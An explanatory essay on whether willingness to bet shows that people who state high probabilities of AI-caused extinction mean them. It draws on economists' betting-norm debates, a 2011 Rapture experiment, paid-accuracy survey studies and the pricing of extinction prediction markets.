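# Willingness to bet as a test of sincerity in stated AI risk beliefs

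## Why people who warn about AI are told to bet

Some of the people who build and study artificial intelligence think it could kill everyone, and many of them put a probability on it, commonly called p(doom). The term has no agreed definition. Some speakers mean human extinction, others mean any catastrophe on that scale, and the time limits vary or are missing. Sceptics who hear a high figure often challenge the speaker to bet. They reason that people risk nothing by talking, so someone who turns down a fair bet probably doesn't believe their own prediction. The challenge rests on a rule called the betting norm, under which a person who states a confident prediction should accept a fair bet on it or stop asserting it. Economists developed the rule in disputes over metal prices, elections and unemployment before they applied it to AI.

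In September 2026 the figures reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) counted more than 150 million views of the post within two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quoted Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, as saying that more senior employees were generally more worried.

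People in the field already knew this. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed older figures: 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hinton's figure is for extinction, while Amodei's is for things going "really, really badly".

Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and many readers took Hubinger's post for fear marketing. Richard Seymour made that case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that when insiders say their product could wipe out humanity, they mean that their work matters more than anything else and deserves investment to match. Axios reported that other critics suspected the companies of inviting regulation that would suit only the leading firms.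 *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the milder claim that a warning can be sincere and still advertise the product, whether or not the speaker intends it, because customers will conclude that a machine powerful enough to end civilization can also handle everyday tasks like email.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, answered in October with *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He pointed first to people with no commercial motive. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties, over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger. Alexander also noted that in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei was already debating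 whether superintelligence might destroy humanity, and that Amodei had no job in the technology industry at the time.

That is good evidence against the idea that the companies invented the fear to lift their share price. It is weaker evidence against Serazio's argument, which doesn't depend on anyone lying. It also leaves open whether a researcher who says "10%" means it the way a bookmaker means odds. Axios noted that people in a lab can use the figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

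### From odds to a probability

A bet promises to close that gap, because every set of odds has a break-even point. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, two people who signed themselves Remmelt and Marcus published the following terms. If the AI market did not crash by the end of 2026, Remmelt would pay Marcus $5,000. If it did, Marcus would pay Remmelt $25,000. Call the chance of a crash p. Remmelt's average result is then

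25,000 × p − 5,000 × (1 − p),

which comes to zero when p is 5,000 ÷ 30,000, or 16.67%. This is the implied probability of the bet: one side's stake divided by the sum of both stakes. Remmelt gains on average if the true chance is higher, and Marcus gains if it is lower.

The agreement therefore gives only a bound on each person's belief. Remmelt might think a crash 17% likely or 70% likely. To find the figure, someone would have to gradually worsen the terms until Remmelt refused the bet.

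Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, built a theory of probability on the idea that the strength of a belief lies in how far a person would act on it. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", he regarded the lowest odds a person will accept as a basically sound measure of that strength. He considered the measure inexact because an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many, some people enjoy gambling while others hate it, and the offer of a bet may change the opinion it is supposed to measure. Ramsey had thus anticipated many of the objections economists later raised to betting as a test.

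A person who thinks an event has a just over 10% chance of happening should be willing to stake $1 to win $9 if it does. If the event is human extinction, however, nobody would be left to collect the $9.

### The betting norm

Advocates of betting hold up a wager from 1980 as a model. Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb*, expected population growth to make raw materials scarce and expensive. Julian Simon, an economist, offered to bet that they would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked five metals, $1,000 worth in all, and the two sides agreed that after ten years the loser would pay the inflation-adjusted change in their total price. By 1990 all five metals were cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

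Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, wanted to turn such one-off bets into an institution. He promoted "idea futures", markets in which people would trade on the answers to scientific and public questions, and by 1995 he and two co-authors were publishing accounts of the project. During the 2012 American election, Nate Silver, whose statistical model made Barack Obama the favourite, offered to bet one of his critics. The public editor of the *New York Times*, which hosted Silver's blog, found the offer unseemly. Hanson's colleague Alex Tabarrok replied with *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Tabarrok, 2012), which gave the norm of betting on one's beliefs its slogan. He argued that a bet costs the bullshitter more than the honest forecaster, so a willingness to bet signals honest belief. At his own model's odds, between 3 and 4 to 1, Silver should have been happy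 to take either side, and a coin toss could have decided which. Tabarrok also proposed holding part of Silver's salary in escrow.

Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason, took the norm furthest. In a short Econlib post of January 2016, he wrote that he had believed since childhood that only fools bet, until he met Hanson. He had come to think that people who do not bet are "knaves", and he had several other insults for intellectuals who decline. He gave his purpose in a July 2013 Econlib post, which said that serious thinkers are hard to find among the many people who exaggerate, speak vaguely and claim that events have vindicated them. A betting norm, he argued, would quiet those people and let the serious thinkers hear one another. He also took what he called the Bettor's Oath, a promise not to shame a losing opponent.

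LessWrong, an internet forum at the centre of the debate about AI risk, describes betting on one's beliefs as virtuous. It advises anyone offered a bet either to accept it or to revise their beliefs until the bet no longer looks profitable, with exceptions for problems such as doubt about whether the other side will pay. So when Caplan looks for AI pessimists to bet against, as he did again in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), he is holding many of them to a rule that their own community endorses.

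### Sincerity, confidence and accuracy

A bet might show whether a speaker means a claim, how confident they are, or whether they are right. The critics of September 2026 disagreed about which of these was in doubt. Seymour treated the warnings as expressive statements, which convey importance or concern and need not match what anyone expects to happen. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected to Hubinger's 10% figure, arguing that no data, model or observation supports it and that nobody has a record of forecasting such events. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted that some people at the companies really hold the belief but argued that they are mistaken.

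Tabarrok's tax is supposed to deter insincere claims. Suppose a pundit says publicly that a crash in the AI market is 20% likely, and accepts Remmelt's side of the bet above. If the pundit means it, the bet is worth $1,000 on average (0.2 × $25,000 less 0.8 × $5,000). If the pundit privately thinks the chance is 1%, the same bet loses $4,700 on average. That expected loss is the tax, and it deters exaggeration only if it exceeds the profit from exaggerating. Someone whose shares would gain a million dollars from a frightening reputation could treat $4,700 as a cheap advertisement, so a modest wager by a lab employee would not have answered Seymour.

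An accepted bet puts a bound on a person's confidence, as it did for Remmelt, while a willingness to take either side at the same odds gives a figure. Tabarrok's coin toss, which decides who takes which side, is therefore a stricter test than an ordinary bet. The same reasoning applies to any question that people can settle, though nobody proposes to toss a coin for sides with Hubinger. It also answers part of Gold's complaint, because a number with no data behind it can still be a real degree of belief if the person who holds it would act on it.

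The result of a single bet is weak evidence of accuracy. Economists who later re-ran the Simon–Ehrlich wager over other ten-year stretches since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not. Caplan concedes the general point in Econlib (2017), where he compared one bet to one tennis match, which a lucky player can win, and a betting record to a tennis ranking. He had then won all 14 of his bets. If each had been a coin flip, the odds against such a run would have been about 16,000 to 1, but most of them probably weren't close to even. A person who backs only outcomes that are 95% likely will win 14 in a row about half the time, and one of Caplan's readers similarly objected that a count of wins ignores the odds. The record does show that Caplan is good at finding opponents who have overcommitted themselves. Another reader doubted that it shows more, since 14 wins on a single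 subject would be stronger evidence than one win on each of 14 subjects.

### When a bet hides a belief

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, argued in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013) that even an accepted bet need not show what the bettor thinks. Introductory finance teaches that investors should judge an asset by how it fits with everything else they own, and Smith applied this to bets, which are also assets. Tabarrok's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013) recounts that Smith had put this into practice by making bets with two people, each of whom thought him an idiot, and arranging the bets so that he could not lose.

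In *A Brief History of Time*, Stephen Hawking describes a bet he made with the physicist Kip Thorne in the 1970s. Hawking bet that the X-ray source Cygnus X-1 did not contain a black hole, although he thought it about 80% likely that it did. He had spent years working on black holes, and if they did not exist, he would at least win a magazine subscription. Similarly, a researcher whose salary and shares depend on AI could sensibly bet that progress will stall, as a hedge against that loss, while expecting the opposite.

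Tyler Cowen, also at George Mason, compared small personal bets to loyalty to a sports team in a July 2013 post, *Bets, beliefs, and portfolios*. He argued that because a hundred dollars makes no difference to a professor's finances, the professor bets it for expressive reasons and gets pride in return, including pride in being someone who bets. He suggested judging what people really think by whom they married, what they spend and how they use their time. In a sharper form of the argument, Cowen asked why people who can see the future so well don't own a successful hedge fund. Caplan called this the "nuclear option" in *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option*.

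Caplan's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* (2013) answers that portfolios are an even worse guide to what people believe. Nobody can work out a stranger's views on inflation from their investments, let alone their views on anything outside finance. Most people also leave their investments alone for years while their opinions change, and Caplan offered Cowen as an example. People compartmentalize their thinking, so the way to learn what they think about a particular question is to make them bet on it. Tabarrok reached a similar conclusion through a more orthodox argument. There are far more possible futures than there are assets to buy, so investments can reveal only a few coarse beliefs, while a private bet creates a new asset.

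Cowen thought Caplan was contradicting himself by looking for the truth in hundred-dollar bets, since on Caplan's theory of "rational irrationality" people think more carefully as their private stakes rise. The objection has some force against the claim that a small bet reveals more than a career or a mortgage. It has less force against the norm of betting, where the comparison is between a small stake and none. On Caplan's theory, a hundred dollars should discipline a pundit a little, which blogging with nothing at stake should not do at all.

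### Reasons to refuse

A refusal to bet is harder to interpret than a bet, because an honest person can have many reasons to refuse. One is risk aversion, which matters more when the stake is a larger share of the person's wealth. Suppose two people both think a crash in the AI market is 20% likely, but one has $1 million and the other has $10,000. Each can take Remmelt's side, risking $5,000 to win $25,000. Economists often model caution by assuming that every doubling of wealth brings the same gain in satisfaction. On that assumption, the richer person should accept, since the bet breaks even for them at a probability of about 16.9%. The poorer person would be risking half of their wealth and should refuse unless they think a crash is at least 36% likely.

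With a smaller bet of $50 against $250, however, the poorer person's threshold falls to the same 16.9%. Caplan's defenders made roughly this point under his "knaves" post when they argued that even a very cautious person should accept some odds. One of them added that someone too unsure to risk a little money is too unsure to demand laws that put other people's freedom at risk. This argument is stronger against a pundit who claims to be certain than against someone who gives disaster a 10% chance, because the case for acting on a 10% chance rests on the size of the harm.

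Another reason people decline small bets is that the winnings are not worth the bother. Scott Sumner's December 2024 Econlib post explains this most fully. Sumner, an economist of retirement age, had given Donald Trump a 75% chance of winning that year's election when, by his recollection, betting markets had it at 60% to 65%. On his own figures, every dollar he bet on Trump would have earned him an average profit of 15 to 25 cents. He did not bet, because opening an account was a nuisance and a small win would not have changed his life. A large bet would have risked money that was also his wife's, and she would not have enjoyed watching him lose thousands of dollars on politics. Bets with strangers also carry counterparty risk, the chance that the loser does not or cannot pay. Sumner knew he would pay if he lost but could not be sure a stranger would, which made every such bet less favorable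 to him. He also expected that one public bet would bring dozens of demands for more, many too vague to settle, and taunts if he refused.

It is hard to read this and think he was insincere about Trump, because he had published the number and he leaves all his old posts online for anyone to check. His refusal shows that he highly values a quiet life.

A person may also refuse a bet because the offer itself suggests they would lose. Whoever proposes a bet has chosen the question, the wording and the timing, and may know something the other person doesn't. Sumner looked through Caplan's past bets and judged many of the opponents' positions foolish, so anyone who gets an offer from Caplan has reason to wonder what they have missed. Refusing is then a sensible response to his skill. It does suggest that the person's confidence weakens when it is challenged, which is part of what Caplan wants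 to expose.

LessWrong uses the term "operationalizing" for turning a belief into a bet with clear conditions for settling it, and acknowledges that this can be hard. Remmelt and Marcus had to define a crash as any two of three events: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter in which Nvidia sold less than $8.5 billion of data centre equipment. Someone could firmly expect the AI boom to end badly and still not want to bet on those conditions.

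The best analysis of moral distaste for betting comes from Hanson, an advocate of betting. In *Why Do Bets Look Bad?* Hanson asked why so few social circles respect a claim more when its author offers to bet on it. An offer can look hostile among people who thought they were allies. It can also look reckless, or like an attempt by the richer party to win an argument with money. And it brings open greed into a conversation that the participants would like to think they are having for one another's benefit. People sometimes promise the winnings to charity to make the bet look less greedy, but Hanson thought the money looks out of place even then. The distaste must be stronger when the bet is about extinction.

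Hanson did not think such feelings should settle the matter. Cowen had argued that science, journalism and business have long done well without personal bets, and that enthusiasts for betting mainly want to see people humiliated. Hanson replied in *Suspecting Truth-Hiders* (2013) that a restaurant that hides part of its kitchen from the inspector is probably not doing so for the public good, and that people who evade tests of their accuracy deserve the same suspicion. The comparison assumes that a person who declines a bet has something to hide, but Sumner is a fair counterexample.

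In *Some points on betting*, Dourado took a position between the camps. He argued that the prospect of winning should often outweigh the drawbacks of betting, so observers can still learn something from a refusal. But he also expected the norm to scare people into repeating conventional views that nobody would ask them to bet on, and some wild claims turn out to be true. Cowen had called the norm a tax upon ideas. Caplan replied in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that it taxes people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. Tabarrok thought evidence could settle the dispute. Cowen's view implied that small bets would not change what people say, and Tabarrok replied that in practice they do.

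## Experiments that pay people to show what they believe

Several groups of researchers have tested Tabarrok's claim that small stakes change what people say, usually by paying survey respondents for correct answers about politics. But the experiment closest to the AI case involved people who expected the world to end on a specific Saturday in May.

### The end of the world in May 2011

Harold Camping was a Christian broadcaster in Oakland, California, whose Family Radio network had 164 stations and relays. He calculated from the Bible that God would take the saved to heaven in the Rapture on May 21, 2011. Everyone else would suffer on a ruined Earth until October 21, when God would destroy it. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars publicizing the date, including on 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries.

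Reporters found followers who were emptying their bank accounts or winding down their businesses. These look like costly signals, actions too expensive for someone who does not hold the belief. But a believer can also make sacrifices to impress other believers, and outsiders knew of these sacrifices only through the press. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, therefore offered each person a private choice involving money the researchers controlled.

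On two Sundays shortly before the date, the researchers put a table outside a hall where Camping led a Bible study and invited people to take a survey about their beliefs. Each participant received $5 in cash, then chose between another $5 that day and a larger sum in four weeks, when by their own account money would be worthless. On a sheet showing 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, each person circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 now. Coin tosses decided whether the choice would count. If it did, the researchers drew a ball from a bag. A person who had circled the amount on the ball got a check for it, dated four weeks ahead, and anyone else got $5 on the spot. Because the draw sets the amount, people gain nothing by misstating the lowest sum they would accept.

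For comparison, the researchers made the same offer at a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also believe that Christ will return soon, but they hold that nobody can know the date.

The 29 Adventists showed ordinary impatience. Their median answer was $7, meaning they would wait four weeks to get $7 instead of $5. Of the 27 people from the Bible study, the researchers excluded two who were only observing and a mother and daughter who had conferred. Of the remaining 23, one would wait for $200, and the other 22 required at least $500.

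A short calculation turns these answers into probabilities. Let p be the chance that the world carries on, v the later sum that a person considers just as good as $5 today, and d the factor by which they mark down money because they have to wait for it. Then

5 = d × p × v.

The Adventists' median answer gives d = 5 ÷ 7, or about 0.71. If Family Radio members were equally impatient and v is $500, p is 1.4%, so the typical member put the chance of the Rapture at 98.6% or more. Most members had also said in the survey that they were certain. Augenblick and colleagues concluded that the belief was sincere and that social pressure alone could not explain why people professed it.

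The experiment pays believers first, so they don't have to collect after the end of the world. If Camping was right, his followers could spend the $5 in their last days, and if he was wrong, they lost only the chance of a bigger check. Caplan later used the same order of payment in his bet with the AI pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a bet like that, the believer has to repay the money if the world survives. Camping's followers owed nothing, so the researchers did not have to trust them. The followers had to trust the researchers to honor a check in four weeks, but the Adventists' answers suggest that this was not much of an obstacle, at least for churchgoers in general.

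### What the offer could not measure

Because the offer stopped at $500, it could not distinguish a person who was 99% sure from one who was completely sure. Ethics rules kept the researchers from offering more, and they wondered whether believers would also have turned down $5,000 or $5 million.

Weaker beliefs are harder to detect. In theory, a patient person who is indifferent to risk would ask for $10 if they thought the Rapture 50% likely and $25 if they thought it 80% likely. But the Adventists' average was about $20, far above their median of $7, so some of them must have asked for $30 or more without believing in the date. Someone who thought the Rapture 80% likely would not have stood out from them. The experiment worked because Camping's followers were nearly certain and the date was only days away.

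The sample was also small and partly self-selected. About half of the people who picked up the consent form declined to go on, some because they thought the exercise was too much like gambling or like work on the Sabbath. These objectors were probably the stricter believers, so their absence is unlikely to have exaggerated the result.

More awkwardly, some members may have turned down the later money as an act of faith. Augenblick and colleagues assume in their model that followers thought only complete belief would earn them salvation. Someone with private doubts might then refuse $500 to avoid admitting them, even with no other church member watching. The researchers treat this as a way of choosing to believe, and they tested whether a higher price would discourage it. The choice had a 6% chance of counting for some participants and a 50% chance for others, so refusing the later money had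 a higher expected cost for the second group. This made no visible difference, but with 23 people split between the two versions, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

May 21 passed without incident. The researchers then read 1,538 posts from an online forum for people who followed the prophecy. Two hours after the Rapture should have begun, the moderator posted a 6,600-word essay suggesting that Camping had misread the time and that the deadline was midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the new deadline did not account for daylight saving time. The revisions continued until May 23, when Camping announced that a spiritual judgment had occurred.

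Advocates of betting hope that a stake will make people abandon beliefs they cannot defend. In this experiment, the prospect of losing as much as $500 led at most one person in 23 to do so. The case shows that people can sincerely hold an extreme prediction of doom, back it with money in private, and be completely wrong. Critics therefore need better grounds for calling AI pessimists insincere than how extreme their predictions sound, and proof that a pessimist is sincere is not a reason to agree with the prediction.

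### Paying partisans for the right answer

Most research on insincere answers comes from American politics, where researchers can ask about facts already on record and pay for the right answer. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the budget deficit rose under Bill Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. Both fell. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, tested whether people believe such things or just want to praise one party and criticize the other. In experiments in 2008 and 2012, they offered some respondents small payments for correct answers, and the gap between the parties shrank by slightly more than half. In the second experiment they also paid people for answering "don't know", and the gap shrank further. Evidently many partisans knew they were guessing when they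 gave answers that favored their party.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, found much the same in two national surveys, with 618 respondents in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. The questions covered topics such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, with a time limit to stop people looking up the answers. Some respondents earned money for each correct answer, $1 in the first survey and $2 in the second. The researchers measured bias as the share of answers that were wrong in a way that flattered the respondent's own party, minus the share wrong in the opposite direction. Bias was 11.5 percentage points (39.6% minus 28.1%) without payment and 6.1 points with it.

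Tabarrok can cite that drop as evidence that small sums change what people say, but in the same 2008 survey, asking people to be accurate reduced bias about as much as paying them. A third group got no money for correct answers, only a message in red letters saying that it was really important to answer as accurately as they could. Bias was 3.4 points in that group, 3.8 points among people offered two dollars a question and 9.9 points among people who got neither the money nor the message.

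This complicates the idea that paying people reveals their lies. A liar loses nothing by ignoring a request to be accurate, so if a request works as well as money, many of the respondents were probably not lying. Prior and colleagues suggest that some partisans know the right answer and hold it back, while others don't know and make a lazy guess based on which party is in power. When asked to be accurate, the lazy guessers think harder and report a belief they have just formed, not one they had been hiding. Caplan's theory of rational irrationality predicts the same effect when money is at stake.

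The same distinction matters for p(doom). Someone who says "20%" at a party and "5%" when money is at stake may have been posturing at the party, or may not have thought much about the question before money was involved.

### How much of it is insincere

Later experiments often found less "cheerleading", the political science term for answers people give to support their side. Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies*, tried several ways to get people to stop endorsing political rumors they did not really believe, such as the claim among Republicans that Barack Obama is a Muslim. He found that few who endorsed the rumors were merely expressing hostility. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, concluded that cheerleading inflates factual disagreements only modestly. In their experiments, payment cut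 the gap between the parties by about a third.

They repeated the test in July 2020 with questions about COVID-19 and published the results as *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* (2022). The 1,447 Democrats and Republicans in the study each chose a news article to read before answering a question. Offering 25 cents per correct answer raised accuracy by one percentage point, which could have been chance, and offering $1 raised it by three. Without payment, the average gap between the parties was 29 points. Most of the disagreement still looked genuine, even though a false belief about COVID-19 could kill the person who held it.

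Another drawback of using questions about the past as a guide to AI risk is that somebody already knows the answers. Two research projects have paid for predictions instead, with opposite results. In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) asked about 1,000 Americans in September 2024, and a similar number in March 2025, to forecast inflation over the next year. Some would receive a fixed $4 a year later, while others could earn up to $10 depending on their accuracy. Among those offered the fixed payment, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.72% before Donald Trump's return to office to 11.62% after it, while Republicans' fell from 6.02% to −2.12%. Paying for accuracy reduced the difference between the parties' forecasts by about 70%. Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of the disagreement to cheap talk.

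The political scientist Matthew Graham calls this design "betting on the future" and used it to study views of the economy after a Trump victory. He found no evidence that people were exaggerating for political effect, according to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*. Graham has since reviewed two decades of such research. According to PoliSciData's summary of the review, he wants experiments that isolate why people give partisan answers and test whether the same bias affects the political judgments they make outside surveys.

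Paying people can show that part of a disagreement is expressive, but that part ranges from almost nothing to more than two thirds, depending on the subject and the study design. No figure from these studies can therefore be used to discount an unpaid p(doom). People who warn about AI also differ from the partisans in these surveys, many of whom had hardly considered the questions. A researcher who has worked on AI risk for a decade is less likely to be guessing carelessly, but may have more reason to support their side.

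### Trying it on AI risk

No published experiment appears to have compared what people say about AI extinction with and without payment, or to have made them the kind of offer that Camping's followers received. Existing surveys record unpaid opinions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Afterwards, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a severe loss of human power was 70%. Among attendees who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Payment might help to show whether the newcomers were persuaded or swept along by the occasion. But attendees were estimating what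 would happen if AI development went on unimpeded, so nobody could ever score their answers if governments did impede it.

Offering people a choice between money now and more money later would be feasible, but it would work poorly for the probabilities that most AI researchers give. Hubinger, for example, estimates a risk of about 10% within a decade. If savings earn 4% a year, $100 grows to $148 in ten years, so a person who sees no danger should accept $148 in ten years in place of $100 today. A person who expects a 10% chance of extinction should ask for $164, but so should someone with no fear of AI whose savings earn 5.1%. People's patience varies by far more than the difference between 4% and 5.1%, so researchers could learn almost nothing from the answer about whether any one person meant the 10%. Someone who put the risk at 70% over the same decade should ask for $493, which would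 be much easier to detect.

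## Markets and tournaments on human extinction

People already trade on human extinction in prediction markets. On Manifold, a website where anyone can open a market on any question and people trade with play money, James Dillard asked whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100. In June 2026 "yes" stood at 14%, and 814 people had traded. In an election market, such a figure can roughly be read as a probability with stakes behind it. If a ticket that pays $1 when a candidate wins costs 14 cents, everyone who gives the candidate a 20% chance has a reason to buy, and their buying pushes the price up. People who expect extinction have no such reason to buy "yes", because they could never spend the winnings, so the 14% can't be read as a p(doom) in the same way.

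### The collection problem

Suppose a ticket costs q dollars and pays $1 if some event happens. The buyer thinks the event has probability p. An extra dollar is worth u to the buyer if the event happens and v if it doesn't. If it happens, the buyer is ahead by 1 − q dollars, worth u each. Otherwise the buyer has lost q dollars, worth v each. Buying makes sense as long as

p × u × (1 − q) ≥ (1 − p) × v × q,

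so the most the buyer should pay is

q = pu ÷ (pu + (1 − p)v).

For most events, money is worth about as much to a bettor if the event happens as if it doesn't. The price of a bet that pays $1 if the event happens therefore matches the bettor's probability for it, which is why the odds of an ordinary bet imply a probability. A bet that pays out on human extinction is worth nothing to the buyer, whether the probability is 1% or 99%, because the buyer couldn't spend the winnings or leave them to anyone.

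Between these extremes, the price mixes a belief with the value of money in that outcome. Someone who pays 20 cents for a ticket may think the event 20% likely and expect money to be equally useful either way, or may think it 50% likely and expect a dollar to be worth a quarter as much if it happens. An observer who sees only the price can't tell which. The price can also be higher than the probability the buyer has in mind. If a disaster would leave its survivors poor, a dollar might be worth three times as much to them, and someone who thought the disaster 5% likely should then pay almost 14 cents.

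Purchases of "no" are just as hard to interpret. Someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely but would otherwise leave the money in a bank account until after the deadline gives up only the interest by buying a "no" ticket, since extinction would make the bank balance useless too. The pessimist can still spend money before extinction, so a prepaid bet, in which the optimist pays at the start, avoids this problem.

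Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler set out the theory in a 1988 paper, which Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) reprinted as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. They studied three ways of getting an expert to reveal a probability, including scoring rules, which pay more the closer the stated probability is to the outcome. All three can produce the wrong number if the expert already stands to gain or lose from the event and values an extra dollar less when richer. Kadane and Winkler called the absence of such interests the "no-stakes condition". Hawking did not meet this condition when he bet as a hedge against his own research on black holes.

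In Kadane and Winkler's analysis, an expert who values every dollar equally, however rich they are, still reports honestly. Valuing money this way does not ensure honest reports about extinction, because the value of money depends directly on whether extinction occurs, a situation economists call state-dependent utility. Choices about money alone then cannot separate what a person believes from how much they would care about being paid.

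### Why the price isn't zero

Dillard's market stays at 14%, although the formula gives a price of zero, partly because people who expect humanity to survive gain very little by correcting the price.

Consider a market with four years to run, where "yes" costs 5 cents and "no" costs 95. Someone who is certain that humanity will survive can buy "no" and collect $1 at the end. The annual return is

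(1 ÷ 0.95)^(1/4) − 1,

or about 1.3%. If a savings account pays 4%, the optimist should leave the money there. They should buy "no" only when it costs less than about 85 cents, so a "yes" price of up to 15 cents could persist even if every trader was sure of survival.

The effect is much stronger over longer periods. In June 2026 a "no" ticket in Dillard's market cost 86 cents and would pay a dollar in a little over 74 years, a return of about 0.2% a year. With savings at 4%, a certain dollar in 2100 is worth about 5 cents today. If the market used real money, someone confident that humanity will survive would have no reason to trade unless "yes" rose above about 95 cents.

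This slack allows prices that are inconsistent as probabilities. A commenter on a Manifold market about human extinction from any cause noticed that its price was lower than that of another market about extinction by AI. Extinction by AI is one form of extinction, so the first probability cannot be lower. The commenter blamed the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to find a detailed story likelier than a general one. On an ordinary question, a trader could profit by buying the cheaper contract and selling the more expensive one, but here the profit would have been small and years away.

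The LessWrong user scrooge mcduck concluded that these prices "trade more like opinion polls". A reader of Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a list of such markets, called them "mana-weighted polls", after Manifold's currency. A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, who seems to have been answering for Manifold, acknowledged that nobody wants to lock up money for ten years and mentioned loans as a possible remedy. Manifold has since offered interest-free loans on bets. The loans make waiting easier for people who buy "no", but nobody would be alive to collect on "yes".

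Play money makes prices an even weaker guide to belief. According to an older guide by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, people can buy mana with real money and donate it to charity but cannot cash it out. One page displays the trading volume in Dillard's market as $4.2 million, but no one can withdraw that sum in dollars. A trader can therefore buy "yes" to make a point or a joke at hardly any cost, which is expressive betting of the kind Cowen described. Kendiukhov, for example, lists a market on whether an AI that wipes out humanity will settle the relevant markets correctly.

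Rewarding forecasters with reputation has the same defect as rewarding them with money. Metaculus, another forecasting site, gives its users scores for accuracy instead of winnings. A question on extinction can be scored only if humanity survives, and in that case the best possible answer was 0%. A forecaster who cared only about the score should therefore answer 0%, whatever they believed. Yet Metaculus users put the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 at 1.9%, according to a comparison that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that runs forecasting studies. The scoring gives them no reason to answer above 0%, so they presumably want to be honest or useful, or to have others see them that way.

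### Questions that somebody could settle

Several market creators have tried to write questions that would leave someone alive to collect. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* concerns a disaster that most people would survive. It stood at 5%, but with only seven traders. Yudkowsky commented that an AI able to kill that many people would in most cases kill everyone. Buyers of "yes" would profit only if AI killed hundreds of millions of people and Manifold still settled bets. Scrooge mcduck also looked for a more testable question, starting from the observation that the worst plagues and wars are disproportionately worse than middling ones. If Yudkowsky is right that most AI disasters would kill everyone, smaller ones would be a poor guide to the likelihood of extinction.

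Another approach is to cancel the bet if everyone dies. Manifold's market *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* does this, so readers can use its prices to compare explanations for survival, but not to estimate how likely survival is.

One ingenious attempt is a Manifold market that will settle on a poll in 2100. Its creator intends to ask philosophers, AI professionals and any superintelligences that exist by then what probability people should have given in 2023 to doom before 2075. A pessimist could win and collect if humanity survived but later judged that it had been lucky. However, only survivors would vote, and people who have survived a danger may underrate it. Bettors would also have to wait as long as in Dillard's market.

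Kendiukhov opened markets on nearer events, such as whether Yudkowsky will say that he is more than 50% sure AI will kill everyone within a year, and whether there will be a military operation to slow AI development. Bettors can collect on these markets, as they can on bets about protective policy. But the first is a bet on what Yudkowsky will say, and the second depends on how governments see the danger as well as on its size.

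### Paying people to predict each other

Another solution is to pay forecasters without waiting for the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. The hope, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, is that forecasters who expect each other to aim for accuracy will settle on the most accurate answer.

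The idea resembles a newspaper competition that John Maynard Keynes described in 1936, in which readers won by choosing the faces that other readers would find prettiest. Keynes used it to explain how stock prices can drift away from what companies are worth, so the resemblance raises some doubt about using the idea to find the truth.

Karger and Monrad's paper illustrates the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these answers is stable, because anyone who departs from it alone loses the prize. The paper solves this by assuming that Anna always does the serious work, that the others know someone will, and that everyone expects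 serious work to lead to the same answer. Then only 500 million is stable. The last assumption is the hardest to accept for AI risk, where people who have studied the subject for years disagree by a factor of a hundred.

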